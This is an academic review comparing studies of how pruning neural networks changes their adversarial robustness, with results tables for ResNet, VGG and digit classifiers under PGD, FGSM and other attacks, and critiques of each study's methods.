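The experiments used three attacks, each with four budgets. The Brendel–Bethge attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest Euclidean change that causes a mistake. The third attack was 40-step PGD in the max norm. The table shows some of the results for a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, after single weights were pruned by magnitude across the whole network.

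| Test | Dense | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean images | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Up to 70 pixels changed | 47.7% | 48.4% | 46.2% | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| Euclidean change up to 15 | 47.7% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 39.1% |
| PGD, 0.5/255 | 55.2% | 56.9% | 56.3% | 52.4% | 42.8% |

At 93.8% sparsity, the network classified clean images slightly better than the dense one but lost 9 to 23 points under these attacks. In the smaller networks that Guo and colleagues tested, robustness also fell before clean accuracy did.

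The gains at 50% sparsity are much less certain than the losses at 93.8%. Each figure for this network comes from 256 test images, so a difference of two points is about five images. The losses are large and appear under all three attacks, two of which compare the network's output scores directly and so avoid the rounding problem that can stop PGD.

The results also depended on the attack's norm. Under the Euclidean attack, at least one pruning method produced a network more robust than the dense one, even at high sparsity. It was usually a method that removed whole filters. For heavier pruning, removing filters at random worked better than removing the smallest ones, which Merkle and colleagues could not explain. They suggest that a defender who knows the attacker's norm and budget could choose the pruning method to suit, but they think a defender is unlikely to know these.

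### Structured methods and smooth kernels

In *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, Zhong, You and colleagues (2023) tested more than ten structured pruning methods, most of them on the same dense networks and with about 300 epochs of fine-tuning. The next table shows some of the results for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, where each method cut computation by 37% to 45%. The figures come from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) with the best clean accuracy.

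| Method | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, three steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense network | 93.2% | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| SFP (2018) | 93.2% | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| FPGM (2019) | 93.6% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| HRank (2020) | 92.3% | 19.1% | 32.5% |
| CC (2021) | 94.0% | 29.3% | 37.9% |
| LRF (2021) | 93.9% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| Grouped kernel pruning (2022) | 94.0% | 42.2% | 43.5% |
| Grouped kernel pruning with smoothness | 94.1% | 42.6% | 43.9% |

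The pruned networks' clean accuracies differ by at most two points, but their accuracies under FGSM differ by almost 25. Zhong and colleagues conclude that modern structured methods are fragile under attack, often more fragile than older ones. That is true of HRank, CC and LRF, but SFP and FPGM scored slightly higher than the dense network.

The PGD attack was weak. Its nominal budget was 8/255, but three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from its starting value. An undefended network kept 42.6% accuracy, which also suggests a weak attack, because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored only 45.8% under twenty steps. The table therefore shows how the methods compare under a mild attack, but not how much protection any of them would give against a full one.

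Zhong and colleagues trace the fragility to fine detail in the images, meaning rapid changes from pixel to pixel rather than the slower changes that carry broad shapes. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks rely on this detail, which people barely notice and attackers can easily imitate. When Zhong and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from fine detail alone, using one cutoff for what counted as fine, the dense ResNet56 classified 50.8% correctly and three pruned versions classified 55.5% to 57.5%. This suggests that pruning increased the networks' reliance on fine detail.

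A kernel whose neighbouring weights have similar values responds less to fine detail, so they set out to keep smooth kernels. They score the roughness of a kernel k as

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \left| k_j^2 - k_i^2 \right|$$

where a lower score means a smoother kernel. Their method builds on grouped kernel pruning, which divides a layer's filters into equal groups and lets each group drop a different set of input channels. Each group then runs as a small dense layer on ordinary hardware. The new method works in two steps:

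1. It ranks the filters by roughness and deals them out to the groups in a back-and-forth order, so that no group gets all the rough ones.
2. Within each group, it searches for a set of kernels to keep. The search ranks candidate sets by a weighted mix of smoothness and a distance score, which favours kernels that differ from each other but resemble the ones removed.

Simply removing the roughest kernels failed badly. Clean accuracy fell to 91.0% and accuracy under FGSM fell to 25.0%, so the method also needs the distance score.

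Smoothness contributed little in the 56-layer ResNet. Grouped kernel pruning without it reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD, and adding it raised this by 0.4 points. In the 32-layer ResNet it added about four points, but the resulting 32.0% was still below the dense network's 35.4%. In the 110-layer ResNet it added nothing. When Zhong and colleagues applied the same idea to SFP, which removes whole filters, both clean and robust accuracy fell.

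The explanation is doubtful for two further reasons. A ResNet56 pruned by the size of its filters relied on fine detail almost as much as the one pruned by CC, yet it scored 41.8% under PGD, close to the dense network's score. The formula also squares the weights before comparing them, so a checkerboard filter of +1 and −1 weights counts as perfectly smooth even though it responds strongly to pixel-to-pixel changes.

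The same experiments show how much robustness can vary during fine-tuning. At a higher pruning rate of 62.5%, one checkpoint of the smooth-kernel ResNet56 had 92.9% clean accuracy and 32.0% accuracy under PGD. Another checkpoint from the same run had 92.7% clean accuracy and 39.0% under PGD. This seven-point difference is larger than any gain Jordao and Pedrini reported, and they did not report how much their results varied across repeated training runs.

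### Attacks computed on the dense network

An attacker may have the dense network but not the pruned one. For example, a company might download a public network, prune it and ship the pruned version in a device. The attacker can then compute adversarial examples on the public network and use them against the device. This is a transfer attack, whereas a direct attack uses the gradients of the network under test.

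Like any single attack, a transfer attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and usually a looser one than a direct attack. Jordao and Pedrini measured the difference with FGSM on ResNet56:

| Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy of dense network | Accuracy of pruned network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense | 21.6% | 32.7% |
| Pruned | 33.9% | 25.3% |

Under direct attack, shown on the diagonal, the pruned network is 3.7 points more robust than the dense one. The gap in the first row is 11 points, but most of it comes from the mismatch between the two networks, since the dense network also gains 12 points when the attack comes from the pruned one.

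Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) used only transfer attacks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removed 10% to 50% of the filters and fine-tuned after each step. They then computed seven kinds of attack on the dense networks and fed the resulting images to both the dense and pruned versions. Accuracy usually changed by only a few points, and they concluded that pruning does not undermine robustness.

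Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that attacks computed on a dense network usually still work after pruning. Pruning a public network therefore offers little protection against an attacker who has the original. The experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who has the pruned network.

Some of the small gains also have a simpler explanation, which is that the dense networks had trained for only ten epochs and fine-tuning improved them. A ResNet50 with 30% of its filters removed gained 4.4 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it also gained 3.9 points on clean images.

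### The floor effect

The same study allowed very large perturbations. Vora and colleagues set ε to 0.3 for PGD on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual 8/255. For another iterative attack they set ε to 1, which lets the attacker replace the whole image. Under PGD, the four dense networks scored between 7.1% and 7.8% on CIFAR-10, below the 10% they would have scored by giving the same answer for every image.

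This is a floor effect, because a network that already misclassifies 93% of attacked images has almost no robustness left to lose. Small gains near the floor also mean little. If accuracy on attacked images doubles from 4% to 8%, the attacker still succeeds on 92% of them.

The accuracy of networks with ordinary training quickly falls to near zero as the attack budget grows. To avoid this, Merkle and colleagues chose budgets for each network, ranging from one that did almost no harm to one that fooled the dense network on more than half of the images. PGD with a budget of only 1/255 cut the dense ResNet18's accuracy from 85.6% to 34.8%. This was high enough for a pruned network to score measurably lower, and the network at 93.8% sparsity dropped to 15.8%.

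The largest reported gains come from Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*. To make networks work on unfamiliar kinds of images, they trained a ResNet50 on several kinds at once, such as photographs and cartoons, then froze its weights and trained only a mask. The mask tends to remove a weight if its gradients have opposite signs for different kinds of images, which suggests that the weight encodes something specific to one of them. The table shows accuracy under PGD on PACS, a dataset with seven classes and four kinds of images. The network was tested on a target kind that was not in its training data.

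| Budget | Dense, familiar kinds | 80% sparsity, familiar kinds | Dense, target kind | 80% sparsity, target kind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 96.0% | 96.2% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.5/255 | 81.0% | 91.4% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| 2/255 | 35.5% | 69.3% | 24.4% | 46.2% |
| 4/255 | 15.7% | 40.7% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| 8/255 | 5.7% | 12.4% | 4.4% | 4.1% |

At 2/255, the sparse network gained 34 points on familiar kinds of images and 22 on the target kind. At the standard budget, both networks had very low accuracy, and the gain on the target kind disappeared. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, the sparse network scored about four points lower than the dense network on clean images of familiar kinds but 15 points higher at 2/255. At 8/255, the sparse network scored 4.1% and the dense network 2.5%.

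The attack was moderately strong. PGD took five steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten at larger ones. Each step was half the size of the budget, so the attack could use the whole budget. It also lowered accuracy much more than FGSM did, which suggests that the gradients were useful for finding attacks. But Sazdar and colleagues don't report using random restarts or AutoAttack. Tests with AutoAttack have shown that the robustness of other networks was overestimated by more than 34 points, so this gain could shrink considerably.

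It is also unclear whether sparsity caused the gain. The mask was trained for up to 100,000 steps, with masks sampled at random, so the surviving weights had to work in many combinations. The dense network had no equivalent training. Sazdar and colleagues suggest that weights specific to one kind of image may also be the ones that attackers exploit, but acknowledge that these are distinct properties. They tested only the dense network and the one at 80% sparsity against attack. Testing a mask trained without the gradient-agreement rule would have shown whether the rule matters.

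### Why the results disagree

Pavlitska and colleagues group earlier studies by whether the networks were retrained after pruning and by which attack was used. The two studies that found pruning helpful, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, both retrained their networks and did not use PGD. An unpublished 2018 study by Wang and colleagues found that pruned networks did worse than dense ones under FGSM, and that neither withstood PGD. Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that pruning without retraining greatly reduces robustness.

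Retraining cannot be the whole explanation. Merkle and colleagues retrained after every round and still saw large losses at high sparsity, and most of the structured methods that Zhong and colleagues tested were fine-tuned for hundreds of epochs. Jordao and Pedrini applied HRank to ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned the result, and found a gain of 3.2 points under FGSM at 8/255. Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned after applying HRank to the same network and dataset, but found a loss of 2.8 points at about 2.6/255 and 20.5 points at 25.5/255.

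Both studies used the same network, dataset, selection rule and type of attack. The clearest difference is how much they pruned. One removed a tenth of the filters, while the other removed enough to save 37% of the computation. The training schedules and budgets also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. It is, however, consistent with the results of Merkle and colleagues, who found that robustness changed little up to 75% sparsity and then fell.

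*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still describes the findings as contradictory. It suggests that pruning's effect on robustness depends on whether researchers remove weights or larger structures, when they prune, which pruning rule they use and whether the network had adversarial training. The attack also matters, since its source, number of steps and budget can each change the apparent effect.

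The same paper describes earlier work as showing that structured pruning with ordinary training can compete with adversarial training. Jordao and Pedrini's experiments do not support that claim. They compared pruning with other defences on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with noise, blur and similar damage not designed to fool a particular network. Pruning filters raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while the best of the other defences raised it by 7.5. Those defences were forms of data augmentation, such as blending or cutting out parts of training images, and none trained the network on gradient-based attacks.

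## Experiments on adversarially trained networks

A network trained in the ordinary way has almost no robustness at the standard perturbation budget, so pruning can't reduce it much. An adversarially trained ResNet18, by contrast, classifies about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD at 8/255, so a loss of five or ten percentage points from pruning would be easy to see.

### The capacity argument

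Mądry and colleagues argue that a decision boundary that holds under attack is more complicated and needs a larger network, which is the main reason to expect pruning to reduce robustness. Suppose, for example, that two points of one class lie at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and a point of another class lies at (2, 1). The straight line y = 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.6, each point can end up anywhere in a square with sides of 1.2. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates them by class, so the boundary has to bend.

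Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, found that adversarial training left fewer weights near zero in a VGG16 than ordinary training did. Magnitude pruning depends on having many such weights, so they expected adversarially trained networks to be harder to prune.

If the argument is right, pruning should reduce robust accuracy before clean accuracy. Comparing the pruned network with its dense parent can test this. A network that is small from the start should also fail to become robust, but many studies don't train a small network from scratch to check.

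### Comparisons with the dense parent

In *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks* (2018), Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three convolutional layers on a mix of clean images and PGD examples. They removed the smallest weights or filters in one step and then fine-tuned the network. They compared the pruned networks only with the original unpruned network.

| Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.3 |
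|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| 85%, as single weights | 99.0% | 92.0% |
| 94%, as single weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| 40%, as whole filters | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| 65%, as whole filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |

Pruning whole filters to remove 65% of the parameters lowered robust accuracy by 17 points but clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, as expected from the capacity argument. Pruning individual weights did much less harm.

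Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, from a wide ResNet trained on PGD examples, fit the argument less well. The dense network's accuracy under seven-step PGD was 47.1%. It was 47.3% after pruning removed 70% of the weights and 47.8% after filter pruning removed half the parameters. Between 80% and 94% sparsity, the pruned network was more robust than the dense one but less accurate on clean images, the reverse of the pattern on digits. They suspect that the smaller network used more of its capacity for attacked images. When they trained the same network on FGSM examples instead, robustness did fall before clean accuracy. At 94% sparsity, accuracy under PGD dropped from 41.5% to 31.6%, while clean accuracy dropped by less than a percentage point.

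In 2026, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* repeated the digit experiment with a similar network and five training runs per setting. The dense parent, again the baseline, scored 91.2% under PGD. Networks retrained after losing 20%, 40% or 60% of their weights scored between 91.3% and 92.3%, and the network at 80% sparsity scored 89.6%. The standard deviation across runs was 0.9 to 1.5 points, so only the result at 80% hints at a loss.

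The same paper simulates hardware defects by setting random surviving weights to zero without retraining, which is in effect random pruning without fine-tuning. Adversarially trained networks tolerated this less well than ordinarily trained ones, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed. With 40% of the weights set to zero, the dense adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% clean accuracy. A network already pruned by 40% averaged 93.6% at the same fault rate. However, the dense network's results had a standard deviation of 31 points across the five runs, so this isn't good evidence that pruning protects against faults.

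Ye and colleagues got a more extreme result on CIFAR-10. When they pruned adversarially trained ResNet18 networks without retraining them, almost all fell to 10% accuracy, which is chance level.

### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Someone who needs a small robust network could train one from scratch instead of pruning a larger one. Earlier research found that this often works just as well with ordinary training. Ye and colleagues tested it with adversarial training. They built each network at five widths, doubling the width each time, and compared narrow networks trained from scratch with wide networks pruned to the same width. They pruned whole filters, so both had the same layers.

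They pruned with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which avoids searching through masks directly. It keeps two versions of the weights. One, θ, has no sparsity limit, so gradient descent can train it. The other, z, must always satisfy the limit. A third set of numbers, u, adds up the differences between them. In its standard form, the method repeats four steps:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images, using the network with weights θ.
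2. Update θ by gradient descent to reduce the adversarial loss plus a penalty, (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², where ρ sets the penalty's strength.
3. Compute θ + u, keep the allowed number of filters with the largest norms and set the rest to zero. The result is the new z.
4. Add θ − z to u.

The third step projects θ + u onto the closest point that satisfies the sparsity limit. When pruning single weights, it keeps the largest entries instead of the largest filters.

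Suppose a layer may keep only one of two weights, 0.8 and 0.3. The first projection gives z = (0.8, 0), and u becomes (0, 0.3). The penalty now pulls the second weight towards −0.3, so it will probably shrink, and removing it later will do little damage. But if the adversarial loss holds it at 0.3, its entry in u grows to 0.6 in the next round. One round later, θ + u is (0.8, 0.9), so the projection keeps the second weight and drops the first. One-step magnitude pruning would have permanently removed the second weight. ADMM lets the adversarial loss influence the mask, but it may not find the best mask because the loss is not convex.

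The table shows clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet18 and narrower versions of it. The last column gives results for one-step pruning followed by retraining, without ADMM.

| Width | Trained from scratch | Pruned from full width with ADMM | Pruned from full width in one step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 82.7% / 49.3% | – | – |
| 1/2 | 77.3% / 47.3% | 81.8% / 48.0% | 80.8% / 46.4% |
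| 1/4 | 77.4% / 45.0% | 78.9% / 47.2% | 78.6% / 46.2% |
| 1/8 | 71.2% / 42.5% | 71.8% / 42.9% | 69.5% / 42.1% |
| 1/16 | 57.2% / 34.4% | 64.2% / 38.0% | 60.3% / 36.2% |

Networks pruned with ADMM were more robust than networks of the same size trained from scratch, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, but less robust than the full ResNet18, by 1.3 points at half width and 11.3 points at one-sixteenth width. One-step pruning beat training from scratch at only two of the four widths, so part of the advantage comes from ADMM. Differences of less than a point mean little because the researchers chose each checkpoint by its loss on the test images.

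The digit experiments provide more evidence about capacity. The narrowest classifier was the same size as the one Mądry and colleagues started with. Trained adversarially from scratch, it scored 11.35% with or without an attack, the same as labeling every test image "1". A network of that size pruned from one eight times as wide reached 97.3% clean accuracy and 92.2% robust accuracy.

A network of this size can therefore represent a robust boundary, but the usual training fails to find it. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights and three optimisers, with ten random seeds each. Most combinations failed with every seed, but one averaged 70.5% robust accuracy. They suggest that extra parameters help mainly during training, by keeping the optimiser from getting stuck. This claim is weaker than the original capacity argument and is compatible with pruning after training.

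### Robust lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed for ordinary training, offers another explanation of why pruned networks do well. It holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the whole network when trained alone from its original initial weights. On this view, a pruned network's success depends on the combination of its mask and initial weights.

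Ye and colleagues tested the hypothesis on digits by giving narrow networks the initial weights of wider ones. Only four of ten combinations trained successfully, and three of those four used widths at which networks also train from random weights. They concluded that the hypothesis needed more study under adversarial training.

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, did find winning tickets. They trained the network adversarially for one epoch, removed about the smallest 20% to 30% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and repeated this up to four times. They then trained the subnetwork in full. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD.

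| Sparsity | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (dense) | 49.4% | 44.7% |
| 30% | 45.5% | 45.6% |
| 60% | 48.0% | 45.6% |
| 80% | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 95% | 39.4% | 40.1% |

Tickets at up to 80% sparsity showed no noticeable loss compared with the dense parent. But the ResNet18 ticket at 30% sparsity scored almost three points lower than the one at 80%, so chance or the choice of checkpoint probably moves these results by a few points.

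They think the earlier search failed because it removed the same share of weights from every layer, which turns layers with few weights into bottlenecks. They instead ranked the weights of all layers together, which lets small layers keep a larger share.

Wang, Liao and colleagues also pruned fully trained networks, retrained them, and compared the results with networks that had the same structure but new random weights. When pruning removes an equal share of filters from each layer, the comparison network is a small network trained from scratch. With 90% pruned this way, the heaviest setting, ResNet18 reached 46.2% robust accuracy with inherited weights and 45.5% with random ones. VGG16 did better with random weights, at 42.4% against 41.2%. They report that inherited weights helped more often with other pruning rules. So the large advantage on digits doesn't hold for every network that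 is big enough to train from scratch.

Their explanation is that sparsity itself makes a network robust. They base this on an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, given by the product of the layers' p-norms, and set p = 0 so that each norm counts non-zero weights. But their theorem covers only p = 2 and the max norm, so it gives no guarantee based on that count.

Another experiment suggests that the order of training also matters. A winning ticket was trained first, and its weights were put back into the full network. The pruned weights were then restored at their initial values, and the whole network was trained. VGG16 reached about 47.5% robust accuracy this way, compared with 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training. The final network was dense, so the gain cannot come from having fewer weights.

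### Letting removed weights return

Training with a fixed mask cannot restore weights that were pruned by mistake early on. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let the mask change during adversarial training, mainly to reduce robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it keeps rising on training images. Their dense ResNet18's robust test accuracy under twenty-step PGD peaked at 51.1% and fell to 43.6% by the end of training.

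The Flying Bird method starts from a random sparse network and never trains a dense one. Every 2,000 training steps, it removes a share of the remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes and adds back the same number of missing weights where the adversarial gradient is largest. A missing weight is zero, but its gradient still measures how quickly the loss would fall if the weight moved. Returning weights start at zero, so adding them does not immediately change the network's output. The share replaced starts at 50% and shrinks during training.

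Flying Bird+ also adjusts the number of weights. It removes more if the gap between robust accuracy on training and held-out images has widened in most of the recent epochs, and adds more if the held-out loss has stopped improving.

They also tested Robust Bird, which prunes before adversarial training. It trains the network on clean images for a few epochs, until the set of smallest weights stops changing much, then removes those weights. Ye and colleagues had considered pruning before adversarial training infeasible, because adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero.

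The study compares these methods with the dense network and a small dense network that has as many parameters as the sparse ones. The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity.

| Network | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Clean accuracy at best checkpoint | Computation per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 51.1% | 43.6% | 81.2% | 100% |
| Small dense | 46.8% | 45.5% | 77.1% | 3% |
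| Random mask | 47.1% | 45.0% | 75.3% | 10% |
| Robust Bird | 49.1% | 46.6% | 78.0% | 15% |
| Flying Bird | 51.0% | 48.1% | 79.6% | 18% |
| Flying Bird+ | 50.9% | 49.3% | 80.0% | 9% |

Flying Bird+ was 5.7 points more robust than the dense network at the end of training, but 0.2 points less robust at the best checkpoint. Sparsity thus prevented most of the late decline in robustness without raising the peak. Saving the dense network's best checkpoint gives about the same robustness, though matching it with a tenth of the weights is still a strong result.

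At their best checkpoints, Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ also beat the small dense network by about four points with a similar number of weights, so capacity depends on more than the number of weights. The random mask gained only 0.3 points over the small network, so it matters which weights remain. But Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ need roughly three to six times as much computation as the small network, even with code that skips every zero. Robust Bird lost two points compared with the dense network, which shows that pruning beforehand is possible with a moderate loss. On CIFAR-100, masks from ordinary training worked slightly better than masks from adversarial training.

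Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020), in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*, had already combined regrowth with some of ADMM's machinery. They objected that ADMM needs a separate sparsity target for each layer, and an extra cut at the end because θ may not fully reach the limit. Dynamic Network Rewiring needs only one target for the whole network. It minimises

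$$\beta\Big(L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|\theta_\ell \odot m_\ell - z_\ell\|_2^2\Big) + (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

where z is now a copy of the masked weights from the start of the epoch and β is 0.5. The middle term discourages large changes to the surviving weights within an epoch.

After each epoch, the method removes the smallest weights and adds new ones based on momentum, a running average of recent gradients. Layers with more momentum get more of the new weights. For structured pruning, it removes the channels with the smallest norms and restores those with the largest momentum. Because momentum averages over many batches, it should be less noisy than a single gradient.

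The baseline is the dense network, along with rival pruning methods, and there is no small network trained from scratch. The results for VGG16 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, show how much more single weights can shrink a network than channels can:

| Network | Parameters left | Channels left | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 100% | 100% | 50.9% | 13.9% |
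| Single weights removed | 5% | 99% | 51.7% | 14.5% |
| Channels removed | 69% | 74% | 51.1% | 13.5% |

On the CIFAR datasets, Kundu and colleagues could compress a network about ten times as much by removing single weights as by removing channels before accuracy dropped. Neither kind of pruning reduced robustness much, but removing single weights left nearly every channel in place, so the network would run only slightly faster on ordinary hardware. The PGD attack used only seven steps, so a stronger attack might reveal further losses.

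### Writing each weight as a product

*Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, by Li, Qiu and colleagues, introduces Twin-Rep, which changes how the weights train so that most of them end up close to zero, whereas Flying Bird and Dynamic Network Rewiring change which weights exist. Twin-Rep stores each weight as the product of two numbers, θ = W₁ ⊙ W₂, and trains both on the adversarial loss. After 30 of 100 epochs, it removes the weights with the smallest products. When training ends, it multiplies the pairs together, so the final network has no extra parameters.

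The chain rule explains why this creates sparsity. The gradient for W₁ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by W₂, and the gradient for W₂ is the ordinary gradient multiplied by W₁. A small training step therefore moves the product W₁W₂ by W₁² + W₂² times the distance it would move an ordinary weight. If both factors are 0.1, the weight is 0.01 and moves 2% as far. Weight decay, which shrinks all parameters at each step, acts on both factors and so shrinks the product about twice as fast as usual. Small weights therefore tend towards zero unless the gradient of the adversarial loss is large enough to counteract the decay.

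Li, Qiu and colleagues argue that writing each weight as a product of two factors, W₁W₂, adds sparsity without changing the training objective. The adversarial loss is unchanged, but weight decay on the factors adds a penalty. For a given product, the smallest possible value of W₁² + W₂² is 2|W₁W₂|, so decaying the factors amounts to penalising the weight's absolute value, a standard way to produce zeros.

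A second version, Channel-Rep, multiplies a layer's weights by a square matrix during training. Each output channel becomes a mixture of all the original ones, so the channels kept after pruning can carry information from the removed ones.

Li, Qiu and colleagues mainly compare Twin-Rep with rival pruning methods, but they also compare both versions of Twin-Rep with pruning ordinary weights. The table shows the robust accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in that second comparison. It includes the dense networks, but they did not train a small network from scratch.

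| Training method | Dense | 90% of weights removed | 99% of weights removed | 50% of channels removed | 70% of channels removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary weights | 51.1% | 48.2% | 40.5% | 47.4% | 37.1% |
| Twin-Rep | 50.0% | 49.3% | 47.1% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| Channel-Rep | 50.1% | 48.2% | 44.0% | 48.6% | 47.7% |

Twin-Rep scores about a point lower than ordinary weights before pruning and about a point higher at 90% sparsity. Its advantage grows to 6.6 points at 99% sparsity, where it scores four points below the ordinary dense network. Channel-Rep gains even more when 70% of the channels are removed. On VGG16, Twin-Rep kept its robustness at 99% sparsity even when the network was pruned after training and not fine-tuned, because the removed weights were already almost zero. Training that prepares the network for pruning can therefore avoid the heavy damage that Ye and colleagues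 saw without retraining.

### Adding parameters during training

In *GRAPE*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead start with a narrow network and widen it during adversarial training, which controls the order in which parameters become trainable. They state that this is not a pruning method, but it tests whether a robust network needs all its parameters from the start.

GRAPE starts each of ResNet18's eight blocks at a quarter of its usual internal width. At regular intervals, it widens one block by about 15%. The new channels' outgoing weights start at zero, so widening doesn't immediately change the network's output. To choose the block, GRAPE estimates how many independent directions the block's output uses on attacked images and divides this by the block's current width. A high score suggests the block is short of capacity.

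GRAPE, which grows a network block by block, reached 56.9% accuracy under twenty-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.7% for a fixed ResNet18. The grown network had 21% fewer parameters and used nearly the same computation per image. The comparison did not include a pruned network or a small network trained from scratch. Most of the gain came from training the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights, which alone raised the fixed ResNet18 to 56.1%. Growing the blocks in a fixed order until they formed a standard ResNet18 raised accuracy to 56.5%, and choosing blocks by score raised it to 56.9%.

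Without the extra stabilisation, guided growth reached 53.3% with 25% fewer parameters, 1.6 points above the fixed network. This supports the idea that the path of training matters, but the effect is small and was measured on one dataset with one kind of attack. The guided networks also ended up with unusual block widths. Training a fixed network with those widths from the start would show whether the gain comes from the order of growth or the final shape.

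## Choosing channels and weights by the gradient of the adversarial loss

Magnitude pruning, ADMM and Twin-Rep all ultimately choose what to prune by size, so the adversarial loss influences their choice only indirectly. A gradient-based score instead estimates how much the adversarial loss would change if a particular channel or weight were removed.

### The first-order score

Suppose a channel has output a at one position for one image. Removing the channel sets this output to zero, which is a change of −a. If the loss were a straight line in a, it would change by −a times its slope:

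$$L(a=0) - L(a) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

A positive result means that removal raises the loss. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used this estimate to choose channels. A channel has an output at every position of its feature map, so they averaged the product of output and gradient over all positions, took the absolute value, and then averaged over images. They used the ordinary loss. Computing the same quantity on attacked images x′ gives the adversarial score:

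$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_{t,j}\,\frac{\partial L(\theta, x'_t, y_t)}{\partial a_{t,j}}\right|$$

Here T is the number of images and M is the number of positions. Pruning removes the channels with the lowest S first. Scores differ in scale from layer to layer, so Molchanov and colleagues divided each layer's scores by their Euclidean norm before ranking channels across the whole network.

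The score is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the mask. Multiplying every output of a channel by a mask entry equal to 1 leaves the network unchanged, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that entry is the sum of a ∂L/∂a over positions. For a single weight w, the corresponding derivative is w ∂L/∂w.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change. If removing one channel would raise the adversarial loss by 0.3 and removing another would lower it by 0.3, the two channels get the same score. Pruning by the signed score would remove the second channel first, since the network would apparently perform better without it.

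Even so, Molchanov and colleagues got better accuracy with absolute values. Late in training, the average gradient is close to zero, so positive and negative contributions from different images cancel and a signed average barely distinguishes the channels. If the contributions follow a normal distribution around zero, their average magnitude is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the absolute score measures how strongly the loss on individual images depends on the channel.

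The score also depends on whether the sign is removed before or after summing. For example, contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 from two positions add up to 0, but their magnitudes add up to 1. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, compared the two orders when scoring a filter by its weights. Summing the squares of the weights' contributions worked better than squaring their sum, which gave a very poor estimate for large filters because the contributions cancelled.

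### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Channel A outputs 2.0 and channel B outputs 1.0. For simplicity, the attack changes only the gradients.

| Channel | Output | Gradient, clean | Estimated rise in clean loss if removed | Gradient, attacked | Estimated rise in adversarial loss if removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 2.0 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

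Pruning by the clean score removes A, while pruning by the adversarial score removes B. Removing B instead of A raises the adversarial loss by 0.10 rather than about 0.60, but it raises the clean loss by 0.40 rather than 0.10.

These estimates assume that the loss changes linearly as a channel's output falls to zero, which can be badly wrong when the network is confident. Suppose a two-class network has loss log(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the output of a single channel that supplies all the evidence for the correct class. At a = 4, the first-order estimate of the increase in loss from removing the channel is 0.07, but the true increase is 0.68. If an attack lowers a to 1, the estimate is 0.27 and the true increase is 0.38. Attacked images therefore have a practical advantage for scoring, because the network is less confident on them and its gradients are less likely to have vanished.

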